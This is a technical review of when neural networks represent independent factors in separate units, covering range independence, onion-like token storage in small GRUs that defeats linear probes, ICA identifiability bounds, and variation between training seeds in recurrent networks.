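Splitting a variable into a positive and a negative part only sometimes saves energy. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, work out when it does for a single variable that is never negative. The linear code uses the least energy if the probability that the variable is exactly zero exceeds its squared mean divided by its mean square. For a variable that is sometimes zero and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the linear code wins when the variable is zero more than 43% of the time. The linearity assumption is therefore more plausible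 for sparse factors.

### Why the range matters

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that a condition weaker than independence between factors is enough for single units to carry single factors. They study linear codes with more units than factors, non-negative activity, exact linear recovery of every factor, and penalties on squared activity and squared weights.

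A mixed unit that holds w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b could be replaced by two separate units that hold w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. If the factors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the mixed unit's variance equals the sum of the separate units' variances. The mixed unit therefore uses less energy exactly when b² is less than b₁² + b₂².

Suppose both factors have a minimum of −1 and both weights are 1. Each separate unit then needs a bias of 1, so b₁² + b₂² = 2. If both factors are sometimes −1 at the same time, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, so separate units are better. If the lowest sum of the factors is instead −1.3, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.3. Its square is 1.69, which is below 2, so mixing is better. The two options tie when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

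The weight penalty does not change this comparison. For a given strength of each factor in the hidden state, the readout weights are smallest when the factors lie in orthogonal directions, as they do when each factor has its own unit.

### The exact condition

To state the general result, measure each factor from its mean, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimal code has at most one factor per unit if and only if, for every way of mixing the factors with weights w,

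(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σⱼ wⱼ²(min sⱼ)².

The first term is the squared bias of the mixed unit, and the right side is the combined squared bias of the separate units. The covariance term corrects for correlation, which changes the variance of a mixed unit. If any set of weights violates the inequality, the optimal code mixes factors.

The condition also has a geometric form. The matrix F has the squared minima (min sⱼ)² on its diagonal and minus the covariances elsewhere. If all eigenvalues of F are positive, the points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipse. The factors separate when this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every data point. For two uncorrelated factors with minima of −1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside a square with corners at (±1, ±1). If we cut off one corner of the square along the line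 s₁ + s₂ = −1.3 and the factors remain uncorrelated, the new edge passes about 0.92 from the centre and cuts through the circle.

In one experiment, removing a single data point pushed the ellipse outside the hull, and the optimal code changed from separate to mixed. Across many datasets, the inequality predicted which codes would mix, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

The theorem implies that the factors separate if every combination of their extreme values occurs. This simpler condition, called range independence, allows strong correlation. Suppose two factors each take the values −1 and +1, with a correlation of 0.9, and all four combinations occur. The left side of the inequality is 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 for weights of 1 and 1, and 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 for weights of 1 and −1. Both exceed the right side, which is 2. The optimal code therefore gives each factor its own units, even though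 the correlation violates the main assumption of ICA. Conditional independence, by contrast, depends on what an observer can infer from the tokens, not on which combinations of factors occur.

Dorrell and colleagues state the corollary for pairs of factors, but checking pairs isn't enough when there are three or more factors. The earlier example of s₁, s₂ and their product s₁s₂, each −1 or +1, shows why. Any two of these variables take all four combinations of values, but all three are never −1 together, so their sum never falls below −1. With equal weights, a unit that mixes all three has a squared bias of 1, while three separate units have a combined squared bias of 3, so by the main theorem the optimal code mixes them.

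In some cases, neither minimizing energy nor ICA can identify the original axes. For an object on a ring with coordinates cos φ and sin φ, the ellipse and the edge of the data are the same circle, so every rotation has the same energy. With two independent Gaussian factors, the energy is nearly the same for every rotation, because a large sample fills a roughly circular region.

Range independence also favours separate units when the penalty raises activity to a different power greater than 1, and when a factor has several dimensions, such as an angle represented by two coordinates.

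### When the inputs already mix the factors

So far, the network has received the factors themselves. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington extend the theorem to a network that receives a linear mixture x = As and has to reconstruct it. The weight penalty then matters because, if two columns of A point in similar directions, smaller weights suffice when the network encodes the corresponding factors in similar directions too.

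This can make a network mix factors that it would otherwise separate. For two factors that are −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally common, their condition gives a threshold of at least 60 degrees for the angle between the columns of A. Below it, the optimal units mix the factors, however small the weight penalty. The columns of the skewed code from the toy case, (1, 1) and (1, 2), are 18 degrees apart. Linear ICA could separate these factors at any angle above zero, given enough noiseless data.

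Columns can also align in a way that opposes the savings from mixing, and the network then separates factors that it would have mixed if the columns were orthogonal.

### Two frequencies in one recurrent network

The same comparison applies to recurrent networks. Without inputs, a linear recurrent network can sustain only constants and sine waves. Dorrell and colleagues consider a non-negative network that must output cos(ω₁t) and cos(ω₂t) indefinitely, and ask when each frequency gets its own units. They assume a penalty on the recurrent weights large enough to keep other frequencies out of the hidden state.

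The table compares biases for a unit that adds two waves of equal size, both peaking at time zero. Separate units would need a bias of 1 each, so b₁² + b₂² = 2.

| Ratio of frequencies | Lowest value of the sum | b² for the mixed unit | Optimal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | −1.13 | 1.27 | Mixed |
| 3 to 2 | −1.63 | 2.67 | Separate |
| √2 to 1 | Approaches −2 | 4 | Separate |

One comparison can prove that mixing is better, but to prove that separation is better, it must be better for every choice of weights and phases. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of phases, so they are range independent and separate. If one frequency is an integer multiple of the other, the faster wave is at the same phase every time the slower wave reaches its trough. Adding a little of the faster wave with the right phase then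 raises every trough and reduces the bias.

This trick fails at a ratio of 3 to 2 because the faster wave has opposite values at successive troughs of the slower one. If it raises one trough, it lowers the next.

This case is a good test of what drives separation because the waves are dependent. Together they trace a single closed curve, so the value of one leaves only a few possible values for the other. They are not range independent either, since in the table's example the faster wave is at 0 whenever the slower one is at −1, which leaves two of the four corners empty. But the curve still comes close enough to the corners for each wave to get its own unit. At 2 to 1 the waves are also uncorrelated and dependent, yet the units mix them, so neither correlation nor dependence alone can explain the difference.

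Dorrell and colleagues prove the results for irrational ratios and integer multiples. For other rational ratios, their proof covers only waves that peak together, and they rely on experiments for the rest. The 16-unit linear networks they trained followed the predicted pattern in all three cases. In a task of limited length, a ratio close enough to an integer has the same effect as an integer.

They also trained ReLU networks to receive pulses at two frequencies and output waves at the sum and difference of those frequencies, which a linear network cannot do. The ratio of the output frequencies again determined the code. For example, pulses at frequencies 3 and 1 require outputs at 4 and 2, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the theory predicts mixing.

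### Varying correlation and range separately

To test less regular signals, Dorrell and colleagues trained 64-unit ReLU networks to reproduce the outputs of small tanh networks, called teachers. Each teacher had two hidden units, whose activities were the factors. At every step, the researchers chose inputs that moved the teacher's hidden state to a point drawn from a distribution of their choice, so they could change the factors' correlation and range separately.

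The units of the student, a trained ReLU network, stayed specialized when the correlation increased but the distribution kept its corners. They began to mix the factors when corners were removed. Making the corners rarer without removing them had the same effect, but more slowly. This experiment does not show how trained tanh units encode factors, because its tanh units belong to the teacher.

Another experiment used a linear recurrent network that tracked an agent's position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in a random place, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards grew, position and reward became more dependent, but the units kept them separate as long as some rooms had random rewards. When every room had a fixed reward, some combinations of the two factors never occurred, and the units responded to both.

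In this network, the agent's action selects the matrix that updates the hidden state, so the input multiplies the state, much as it does in a network with input-dependent gates. This experiment is the closest of the set to a gated network, although each action selects a whole matrix rather than one gate per unit.

### Factors nobody measured

A unit that responds to a single factor can also look mixed if the analysis leaves that factor out. Dorrell and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network to track three objects. In 80% of rooms the objects were in random places, and in the rest they lay along a diagonal, so their positions were correlated but range independent. As the theory predicts, each unit responded to one object. But when the researchers left one object out of the analysis, the units for that object appeared to respond to both of the others.

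A unit that carries only one factor can appear to mix others if that factor is unmeasured and correlates with them. Suppose three factors have unit variance and each pair correlates at 0.5. A unit carries only s₃, but the analyst has measured only s₁ and s₂. The best linear prediction of the unit's activity from these two factors is (s₁ + s₂)/3, which explains a third of its variance. The analyst would conclude that the unit mixes s₁ and s₂. If the regression also included s₃, the weights on s₁ and s₂ would fall to zero.

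More data on the same two factors would not correct the mistake. An analyst who finds mixed units in a hidden state therefore has to consider whether the list of factors is complete, especially if the listed factors are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues do not think that missing factors explain all mixed responses in the brain, since some neurons clearly combine variables to compute with them.

### Rare combinations

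The theory assumes that the network recovers the factors exactly, so a single data point can change the optimal code. A real network can make a small error on rare combinations if this saves enough energy. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which has a probability of only 0.01. The network reproduced all four points and separated the factors when the penalty on errors was large, but it made an error and mixed the factors when the penalty was smaller.

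Range independence in the data is therefore not quite enough, because the network will represent the extreme combinations accurately only if they are common enough or if errors on them are penalized heavily enough.

Small gaps in the range can also be harmless. In a feedforward ReLU network that output two factors with nine values each, removing one corner combination from the training data did not cause mixing, but removing more of that corner did. Removing combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outwards, left the units specialized.

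### Units that take both signs

The units of standard GRUs and LSTMs can be negative, so they don't need a bias to keep them above zero, and the energy argument doesn't apply to them. Rotating a hidden state that can take both signs leaves its total squared activity unchanged, and rotating the readout weights to match leaves their total size unchanged, so neither the activity penalty nor the weight penalty favours the unit axes over any others.

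Dorrell, Latham and Whittington show that if the units' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation that does more than reorder the units makes some activity negative. A non-negative network cannot use such a rotation, but a tanh network's activity can take either sign.

Tanh units still have a limited range, which might favour separate units in another way. Suppose each unit must stay between −1 and 1, and two factors take all four combinations of −1 and +1. Separate units can hold s₁ and s₂ at full strength, and the squared readout weights add up to 2. Units that hold the sum and the difference of the factors must halve them to stay within range, so the readout weights must double, and their squares add up to 4. If the extreme combinations never occurred, the mixed units would need less shrinking, so the range of combinations could matter here too.

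However, an activity penalty works against this effect because it favours activities near zero, where tanh is almost linear and the limits of its range no longer matter. No theorem shows which effect is stronger in a trained GRU.

Gates might also favour specialized units when a task's factors must change at different times, whether or not those factors are range independent. A GRU's update gate keeps or overwrites a unit's whole value, so a unit that holds s₁ + s₂ cannot replace s₁ and retain s₂ through its gate alone.

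The available evidence suggests that non-negativity helps a great deal to align separate computations with single units. In the networks of Saha and colleagues, 74% of the non-negative softplus units specialized in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh units. The tanh units showed separate parts only after a change of axes. Even a search for the best assignment of tanh units to tasks barely separated them, with a score of 0.08.

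Neither Whittington and colleagues nor Dorrell and colleagues trained a GRU or an LSTM, so range independence is a weak basis for expecting axis-aligned units in a standard gated network. The case would be stronger for a GRU that starts at zero and uses ReLU instead of tanh for its candidate states. Its units would never be negative, because each update averages two non-negative numbers, but its gates would still make the code nonlinear.

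## Can a gated network hide independent inputs from a linear readout?

Small GRUs can store a sequence of independent inputs and repeat it nearly perfectly, even though a linear probe almost never decodes it from their hidden state. Csordás and colleagues found this in the networks mentioned earlier, which memorize random tokens. This should be a favourable case for using ICA to separate sources without labels, because the inputs are independent and the hidden state is close to a linear mixture of them.

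### Memorizing up to nine tokens

In each sequence, a GRU reads one to nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols, and starts repeating them after a marker. While it repeats them, each output becomes its next input. The researchers trained GRUs of six sizes on a million sequences, with five runs per size, and tested them on 5,000 new ones.

To find out how the networks store the tokens, the researchers froze the weights and tried three kinds of change to the hidden state at the end of the input. For each, they checked whether the network repeated the sequence that the change should produce.

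The first assumes that each position has its own linear subspace. The researchers learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions assigned to some positions from one sequence's hidden state into another's.

The second assumes that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, each pair in its own subspace. Pairs are useful when a network sees its own output, because it can look for the pair that begins with the token it has just produced and output the other member. (This fails if a token occurs twice, so the network would need some further mechanism.)

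The third assumes that a token has the same direction at every position and that only its size changes. To replace the token at position j, the researchers added

sⱼ ⊙ (E_new − E_old)

to the hidden state. Here E is a learned vector for each symbol, and sⱼ contains a scale for each unit, which mostly grows or shrinks exponentially with j.

| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Magnitude |
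|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last three columns give the accuracy of the interventions. At the two smallest sizes, only the change in magnitude worked. Its accuracy was only 21% when the exponential and linear terms were fixed rather than learned.

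The magnitude intervention also worked in the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores position as magnitude. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the gates of large networks also close in order, and a separate scale for each unit can imitate that pattern. The case that small networks store position as magnitude also depends on the failure of the other two interventions, on the gates and on the probes.

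### Removing one token at a time

In the 64-unit networks, the update gates of all units close gradually and together over the sequence, so each new token enters the hidden state with less weight than the one before. In the 1,024-unit networks, the gates close sharply at separate positions.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this code, in which each token has 0.4 times the weight of the previous one:

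h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

Suppose there are three symbols, A, B and C, each with its own unit, and the sequence is B, A, B. The hidden state is then (0.4, 1.16, 0). The network recovers the sequence as follows:

1. The largest entry belongs to B, so the network outputs B.
2. It receives B as its next input and subtracts it with weight 1, which leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0).
3. The largest entry now belongs to A. The network outputs A and subtracts it with weight 0.4, which leaves (0, 0.16, 0).
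4. Only B remains, so the network outputs B.

This works for any sequence because 0.4 is less than one half, so the current token's weight is always greater than the weights of all later tokens combined. The researchers call such codes "onion representations" because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next. They trained five copies of the toy model, and all five learned the task perfectly.

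Each subtraction is linear once the token to subtract has been chosen. Choosing a single token from the softmax output is the nonlinear step, and the choice affects the hidden state only because the network receives its output as an input.

Numerical precision limits this kind of storage. The ninth token has a weight of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. If a unit already holds 1, adding 0.0007 still gives 1 in the 16-bit format the researchers used, because that format has no numbers between 1 and about 1.008. But the networks learned the code easily in that format, and the researchers suspect that several units store the same information.

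### Which probes succeed

Csordás and colleagues trained five kinds of probe to decode the whole sequence from the final hidden state. They also trained a second set of GRUs that received only padding tokens while repeating, so these networks never saw their own output. With 64 units, the probes scored as follows:

| Probe | GRU that sees its own output | GRU that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
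| Multilayer perceptron | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU decoder, without its own output | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Probe that removes one token at a time | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| New GRU decoder, with its own output | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The linear probe's score of 0.01 must refer to whole sequences, since random guessing would get a single token right one time in 30. So the score doesn't show that every token is unreadable. In the toy model, the first token is easy to read because it has the largest entry. For sequences of nine tokens, the best linear probe for whether a position holds a given symbol has an R² of 0.84 at the first position, 0.13 at the second and 0.02 at the third. The R² values for all nine positions add up to 1.

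The network's own readout is also linear, and at every step it reads the next token to be repeated from weighted sums of the units. The next token is therefore always linearly readable, but the fifth token in the sequence becomes linearly readable only after the network has removed the first four.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder that does not receive its own output cannot decode an onion representation. This mostly holds for these probes, although the GRU decoder without its own output still recovered a quarter of the sequences. It can't hold for all functions, because removing one token at a time is itself a function of the hidden state, and a large enough feedforward network could compute it.

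The right-hand column shows that a lack of units is not the whole explanation. A probe that only has to give the correct symbol the highest score needs far fewer dimensions than the 261 needed for an exact linear readout. For example, suppose a network places the 30 symbols around a circle and stores each token as its symbol's two coordinates. If each symbol's readout weights are its own coordinates, the correct symbol always scores highest. Nine tokens would fit into 18 units this way, although the R² for any single symbol would be only 0.07.

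A GRU with 64 units has enough units for a code that a linear probe can decode, and without feedback it learns one. With feedback, it could ignore its own outputs and use the same code, but all the evidence suggests that it stores the tokens by magnitude instead. Zhou and Klindt's capacity threshold partly fits this result, since networks with fewer units than effective dimensions do better with nonlinear codes. But their theorem assumes probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, whereas a repeated token has probability 1, and it does not predict the effect of feedback.

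A hidden state can also be linearly readable without storing each position in a separate subspace. In the 256-unit networks with feedback, a linear probe decoded 89% of sequences, but exchanging position subspaces worked only 18% of the time. Storing tokens in pairs would explain this, because each token would belong to two pairs, and changing it would require changing both.

### The hidden state as a mixture of sources

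Csordás and colleagues do not analyse their networks with ICA, but the theorems for linear mixing show where a blind analyst would run into trouble. Let z_{j,a} be 1 if position j holds symbol a, and 0 otherwise. The hidden state of a small network is then approximately

h ≈ Σⱼ Σₐ z_{j,a} (sⱼ ⊙ Eₐ),

plus a part that does not depend on the tokens. The success of the magnitude intervention supports this formula, because it means that replacing a token usually has the effect of adding a fixed vector, whatever the other tokens are. The mixing is therefore nearly linear. Among sequences of the same length, the tokens at different positions are also independent. (If the analyst pools different lengths, they are not, because a fifth token exists only where there is a fourth.)

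The first problem is that there are 270 sources (30 × 9 indicators, which the paper rounds to 300) and only 48 or 64 units. Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem allows more sources than observations, but only if no two columns of the mixing matrix are parallel. If each sⱼ is a single number, as in the toy model, this condition fails for every symbol. The vector for B at the second position is 0.4 times the vector for B at the first, so only a weighted sum of the nine indicators for B enters the hidden state. Under the theorem, B therefore counts as one source with many possible values, and its positions are not separate sources.

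The positions can still be recovered in the toy model because each indicator is either 0 or 1, so a total of 1.16 for B can only come from the first and third positions. A blind method could at best find the 30 token directions, and the analyst would then have to notice that the 512 possible totals along each direction encode positions.

In the trained networks, the scales differ between units, so the columns are not exactly parallel. Suppose one unit multiplies each new token by 0.4 relative to the last and another by 0.5. If a token has the vector (1, 1) at one position, it has the vector (0.4, 0.5) at the next, and the angle between the two is about 6 degrees. The columns then meet the condition that no two are parallel, but separating such similar columns would take a lot of data.

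The second problem is that the 30 indicators at one position are not independent, because exactly one of them must be 1. Their correlations are only about −0.03, but the theorem assumes independence, so it does not strictly apply. An analyst could treat each position as a group of dependent sources, as independent subspace analysis does, but the standard version of that method also needs at least as many observations as sources.

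Sparsity does not help in the toy model either. Only nine of the 270 indicators are active at once, but the condition that Zhou and Klindt use for sparse recovery fails even with a single active source, because a 1 for B at the second position and a 0.4 for B at the first produce the same hidden state.

### Linear mixing without a linear readout

Whether this code counts as nonlinear depends on the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activations are a weighted sum of fixed vectors, from linear accessibility, where each feature equals its own fixed weighted sum of the activations. The small GRUs' code is approximately a linear representation, but it is not linearly accessible. Csordás and colleagues call it nonlinear because a token's position corresponds to a size rather than a direction.

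Garg and colleagues also show that a network can need far fewer units if its decoder is nonlinear. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. With a suitable nonlinear decoder, a number of units proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. A linear decoder that must be accurate for every combination needs nearly k² log m. For 270 features with nine active, these expressions are about 31 and 450. They leave out unknown constants, and the repeat task allows only one symbol per position, so they don't predict how many units the GRUs need.

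A linear decoder needs fewer units if it is allowed to fail on some combinations of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that about k log m units suffice when k of m features are active and the features have random directions, but the constant is large. For nine of 270 features, with no noise and an allowed error of 0.5, the bound requires about 620 units to succeed 90% of the time. The 64-unit GRUs without feedback did nearly as well with a tenth of that, presumably because training can find better directions than random ones and can exploit each position holding only one symbol.

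Some newer methods for finding features without labels resemble the GRU's decoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites the onion result as a reason to look beyond features that one linear map can read. Its sparse autoencoder finds the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats both steps on what remains. But it would not decode the toy model directly. In the example above, it would remove the whole 1.16 along B in one step, then 0.4 along A, and report two tokens instead of three. The GRU avoids this mistake because it subtracts only the weight that belongs to the current position.

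*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests that this is not specific to one algorithm. It evaluates a dictionary of features by its size and by the number of features needed to describe each input. Under its conditions, any dictionary that does as well as possible on both must either be the true one or sometimes use at least twice as many features. In the toy model, 30 token directions describe every hidden state with at most nine features, so a dictionary of 270 token-position features would be larger without needing fewer features per state. The criterion would therefore favour the token dictionary and leave the positions in the coefficients.

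### How far the result generalizes

One objection is that only the smallest networks hide their inputs, while in networks with 512 units or more, each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models also have to store far more features than they have dimensions, so they may be under similar pressure. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

The task is also unusually well suited to storage by magnitude. The network always uses the tokens in the order it received them, and the researchers acknowledge that the code would work for forward or reverse order but not for arbitrary access, where the network might have to report the fifth token first.

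Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, studied a task in which peeling is impossible. At every step, a network must output the input from k steps earlier, and it never receives its own output. If a linear network only shrank its old inputs, the contributions of all ages would be parallel, and a fixed readout could not pick out one age. With two units, the best linear solution rotates and shrinks the state at each step, so each input spirals towards zero and its direction depends on its age.

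When the output has a ReLU and inputs are rare, such networks can also turn the inputs they don't need yet away from the readout, and the ReLU sets their effect to zero. These networks have no input-dependent gates, but the comparison suggests that the small GRUs' code depends as much on feedback and a fixed order as on recurrence.

Networks short of space can also drop inputs instead of hiding them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), two-unit networks on this delay task keep five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with a delay of three or more. They tend to keep a feature at every age or not at all. A failed probe can therefore mean that the information is gone, although the network's accuracy rules this out in the repeat task.

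### Other gated and recurrent models

Csordás and colleagues expect LSTMs to learn similar codes, but they tested GRUs instead because an LSTM has two states to intervene on. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on LSTMs or modern state-space models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, September 2026) lists the GRU result among several counterexamples to the claim that networks represent all features as directions. The others, such as circular codes for days of the week, come from transformers, and the GRU is the only recurrent network in the survey's table of evidence.

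Mamba-2 could in principle store position by magnitude, because its shared gates shrink a stored item without changing its direction. If the same token writes the same vector at two positions, the two contributions are parallel, as in the toy model. This is most likely in the first layer, where the written vector depends only on the token and a few neighbours. In later layers, that vector also reflects the wider context, which could give each position its own direction.

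Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) ran the closest test on large models in *Beyond State Capacity*. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look up, followed by a long list of entries. They then used linear probes on the recurrent state to predict which of 20 professions was listed for that name. The probes did better, and succeeded from earlier layers, when the word "target" preceded the right entry.

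In a version with phone numbers, the researchers changed only the gates at the ten digits of the correct number. Raising these gates made accuracy nearly perfect, and lowering them reduced it to nearly zero. This suggests that the models usually failed because they had stored the number too weakly, not because they had stored it in a form that was hard to read. But the models had to remember only one entry, so there was little need to pack many items into the same directions.

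Other evidence for linear codes in recurrent models comes from tasks that require little memory. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested Mamba and other recurrent networks on tracking whether a count is odd or even, and on tracking the current order of three objects. Linear probes could read the answer almost perfectly from the last layer, but poorly from early ones. This is expected, because the network's readout has to produce the answer from the last layer.

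*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with the transformer Pythia and reported a match for 99.98% of their mid-layer representations. However, standard sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that a single linear step can detect, so the comparison could miss an onion representation in either model.

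## Does gradient descent reach the solutions the theorems describe?

The small GRUs that repeat their input had enough units for a code that a linear probe can decode, but when they received their own outputs, training led them to a different code. Identifiability theorems are of little help in predicting which code training will reach, because they compare networks that achieve the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. A real network trains on a finite sample for a finite time and stops near one of many good solutions. Even if its loss is almost perfect, its hidden state may differ from what the theorems describe.

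### When predictions are only nearly equal

Roeder and colleagues' proof of linear identifiability requires two networks to make exactly the same predictions. Suppose one network correctly gives a symbol a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in a billion. The error raises the second network's average loss by only about 0.000006, but its log-odds for that symbol are off by 6.9. If a direction of the hidden state affects the probabilities of only such rare symbols, a network can distort that direction heavily with almost no increase in loss.

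Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem is general. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions, the usual measure of extra loss, does not guarantee that their final layers are similar. Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a stricter distance between predictions that does guarantee this when it is small.

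Nelson and colleagues study the layers before the last one. In their "near-identifiability" result, "near" means that the hidden states of different networks match approximately. The theorem still assumes that these networks minimize the loss exactly.

Split each network into an encoder f, which computes the hidden state, and a decoder g, which turns it into the output. If two networks have the same outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), so the map T = g′⁻¹∘g converts one network's hidden states into the other's. Suppose neither decoder stretches or shrinks short distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. Then T changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift. After the best rigid motion, corresponding hidden states differ by at most

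c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two hidden states and c_D depends only on the number of dimensions.

The constant makes this bound very weak. In three dimensions c_D is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. To guarantee an error of at most 5% of Δ, L would have to be at most about 0.0000035, and ordinary decoders distort distances far more than that.

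The theorem may still describe the right tendency. When Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, the pairs matched better if the decoders distorted distances less. They also compared separate training runs of larger models. The table gives the average mismatch as a percentage of the largest distance between hidden states:

| Models | Best reordering of units | Best rigid motion | Best linear map | ICA, without paired data |
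|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia language models, 160 million parameters | 22% | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 38% | 21% | 18% | 31% |

For the last column, they applied ICA to each model separately. This achieved 25% of the improvement from the best rigid motion for Pythia and 40% for ResNet-18. So ICA makes the runs more alike but leaves most of the mismatch. To guarantee that the runs recover the true factors, their theorem also requires independent, non-Gaussian factors, a path from factors to data that nearly preserves distances, and perfect reconstruction.

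### Does the theorem cover a recurrent hidden state?

One can treat the hidden state at step t as an inner layer and the computation from it to the later outputs as the decoder. A gated network will usually violate the assumptions about this decoder. Different hidden states must produce different outputs, but a GRU's outputs may not depend on many directions of its state. The decoder must also nearly preserve distances, but a unit that keeps 90% of its value at each step retains only about 35% after ten steps.

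The hidden states must also fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Discrete factors produce separate points instead, and the conclusion can then fail completely. In the toy case, suppose the hidden states (s₁, s₂) are the four corners of a square and a map swaps the two on the left. The swap preserves distances exactly near each corner, so L is zero. But it turns s₂ into s₁s₂, the product code, from which no linear probe can recover s₂.

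### How much data does nonlinear ICA need?

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studies the contrastive method that uses an auxiliary variable u, such as a segment number or a class label. The error ε is 1 minus the MCC. Jiang's theorem gives the number of samples needed to reach this error with probability 1 − δ, up to a constant factor, as

n ∝ (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

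Here d is the number of sources, and Δ now stands for the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sources' distributions under two values of u. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of sources takes about twice as much. Lyu and Fu published the first finite-sample bound for this method in 2022, but it converges more slowly.

The theorem assumes independent samples, a smooth and invertible mixing, an encoder of limited complexity, and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss on the sample. A second version covers stochastic gradient descent, but it assumes the loss has a steep enough slope wherever it is above its minimum. This assumption rules out the main worry, which is that training gets stuck in a worse solution.

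A positive Δ is also not enough for identifiability. Suppose u has two values and affects only the first of three sources. Then Δ is positive, but one can mix the other two sources nonlinearly without changing the distribution of the data for either value of u. No amount of data could separate them, so the bound can hold only if u also satisfies something like the earlier variability condition.

Jiang's simulations give little support to the predicted rate. Going from 500 to 10,000 samples should reduce the error by a factor of about 4.5, but the error fell in only one of 15 training set-ups, where the fitted trend was a decrease of about 0.4%. Longer training increased the error, which rose from 0.53 after 1,000 steps to 0.65 after 10,000 with 5,000 samples and ten sources. The paper also reports an experiment in which 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 with the same number of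 sources and the same Δ. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the paper's rule of thumb of 500d/Δ samples is unreliable.

Jiang blames optimization, and one test partly supports this. When training started near the true solution, the error did fall with more data, but only from 0.58 to 0.51.

The bound does not cover a GRU trained on prediction. It also doesn't strictly apply if an analyst uses the contrastive method on a GRU's saved hidden states, because successive states of one sequence are not independent samples. In that case, the number of sequences may matter more than the number of steps.

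### How much do recurrent networks differ between seeds?

Even networks that reach an exact optimum can differ from one another. Locatello and colleagues found large differences between autoencoders trained with different random seeds. Researchers have studied the same question in recurrent networks since at least 2019, when Maheswaranathan and colleagues published *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across recurrent networks*. According to *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), that paper found that trained networks may share topological features while the geometry of their hidden states varies widely. For example, a network that remembers three bits needs eight stable states, but the task does not determine where they lie.

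*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical hyperparameters can learn qualitatively different solutions. Their outputs agree on the training task, so the differences may appear only on other inputs.

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks to find out what controls this variation. Most were tanh networks with 128 units, and each condition had 50 seeds. The four tasks were to remember the latest bit on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate sine waves, and track a position from velocities. They stopped training each network soon after it reached a fixed low error, so that networks trained from different seeds had similar losses.

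They measured the spread between seeds in three ways. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next hidden state from recent ones, then compared the rules after the rotation that best aligned them. For weights, they compared recurrent matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the errors varied when the trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

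| Factor increased | How they varied it | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More channels, a longer delay or an extra output | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | A scaling parameter that makes hidden features change more in training | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Network size | More units, with feature learning held constant | Falls | Falls | Falls |
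| Regularization | A penalty that favours low-rank or sparse weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

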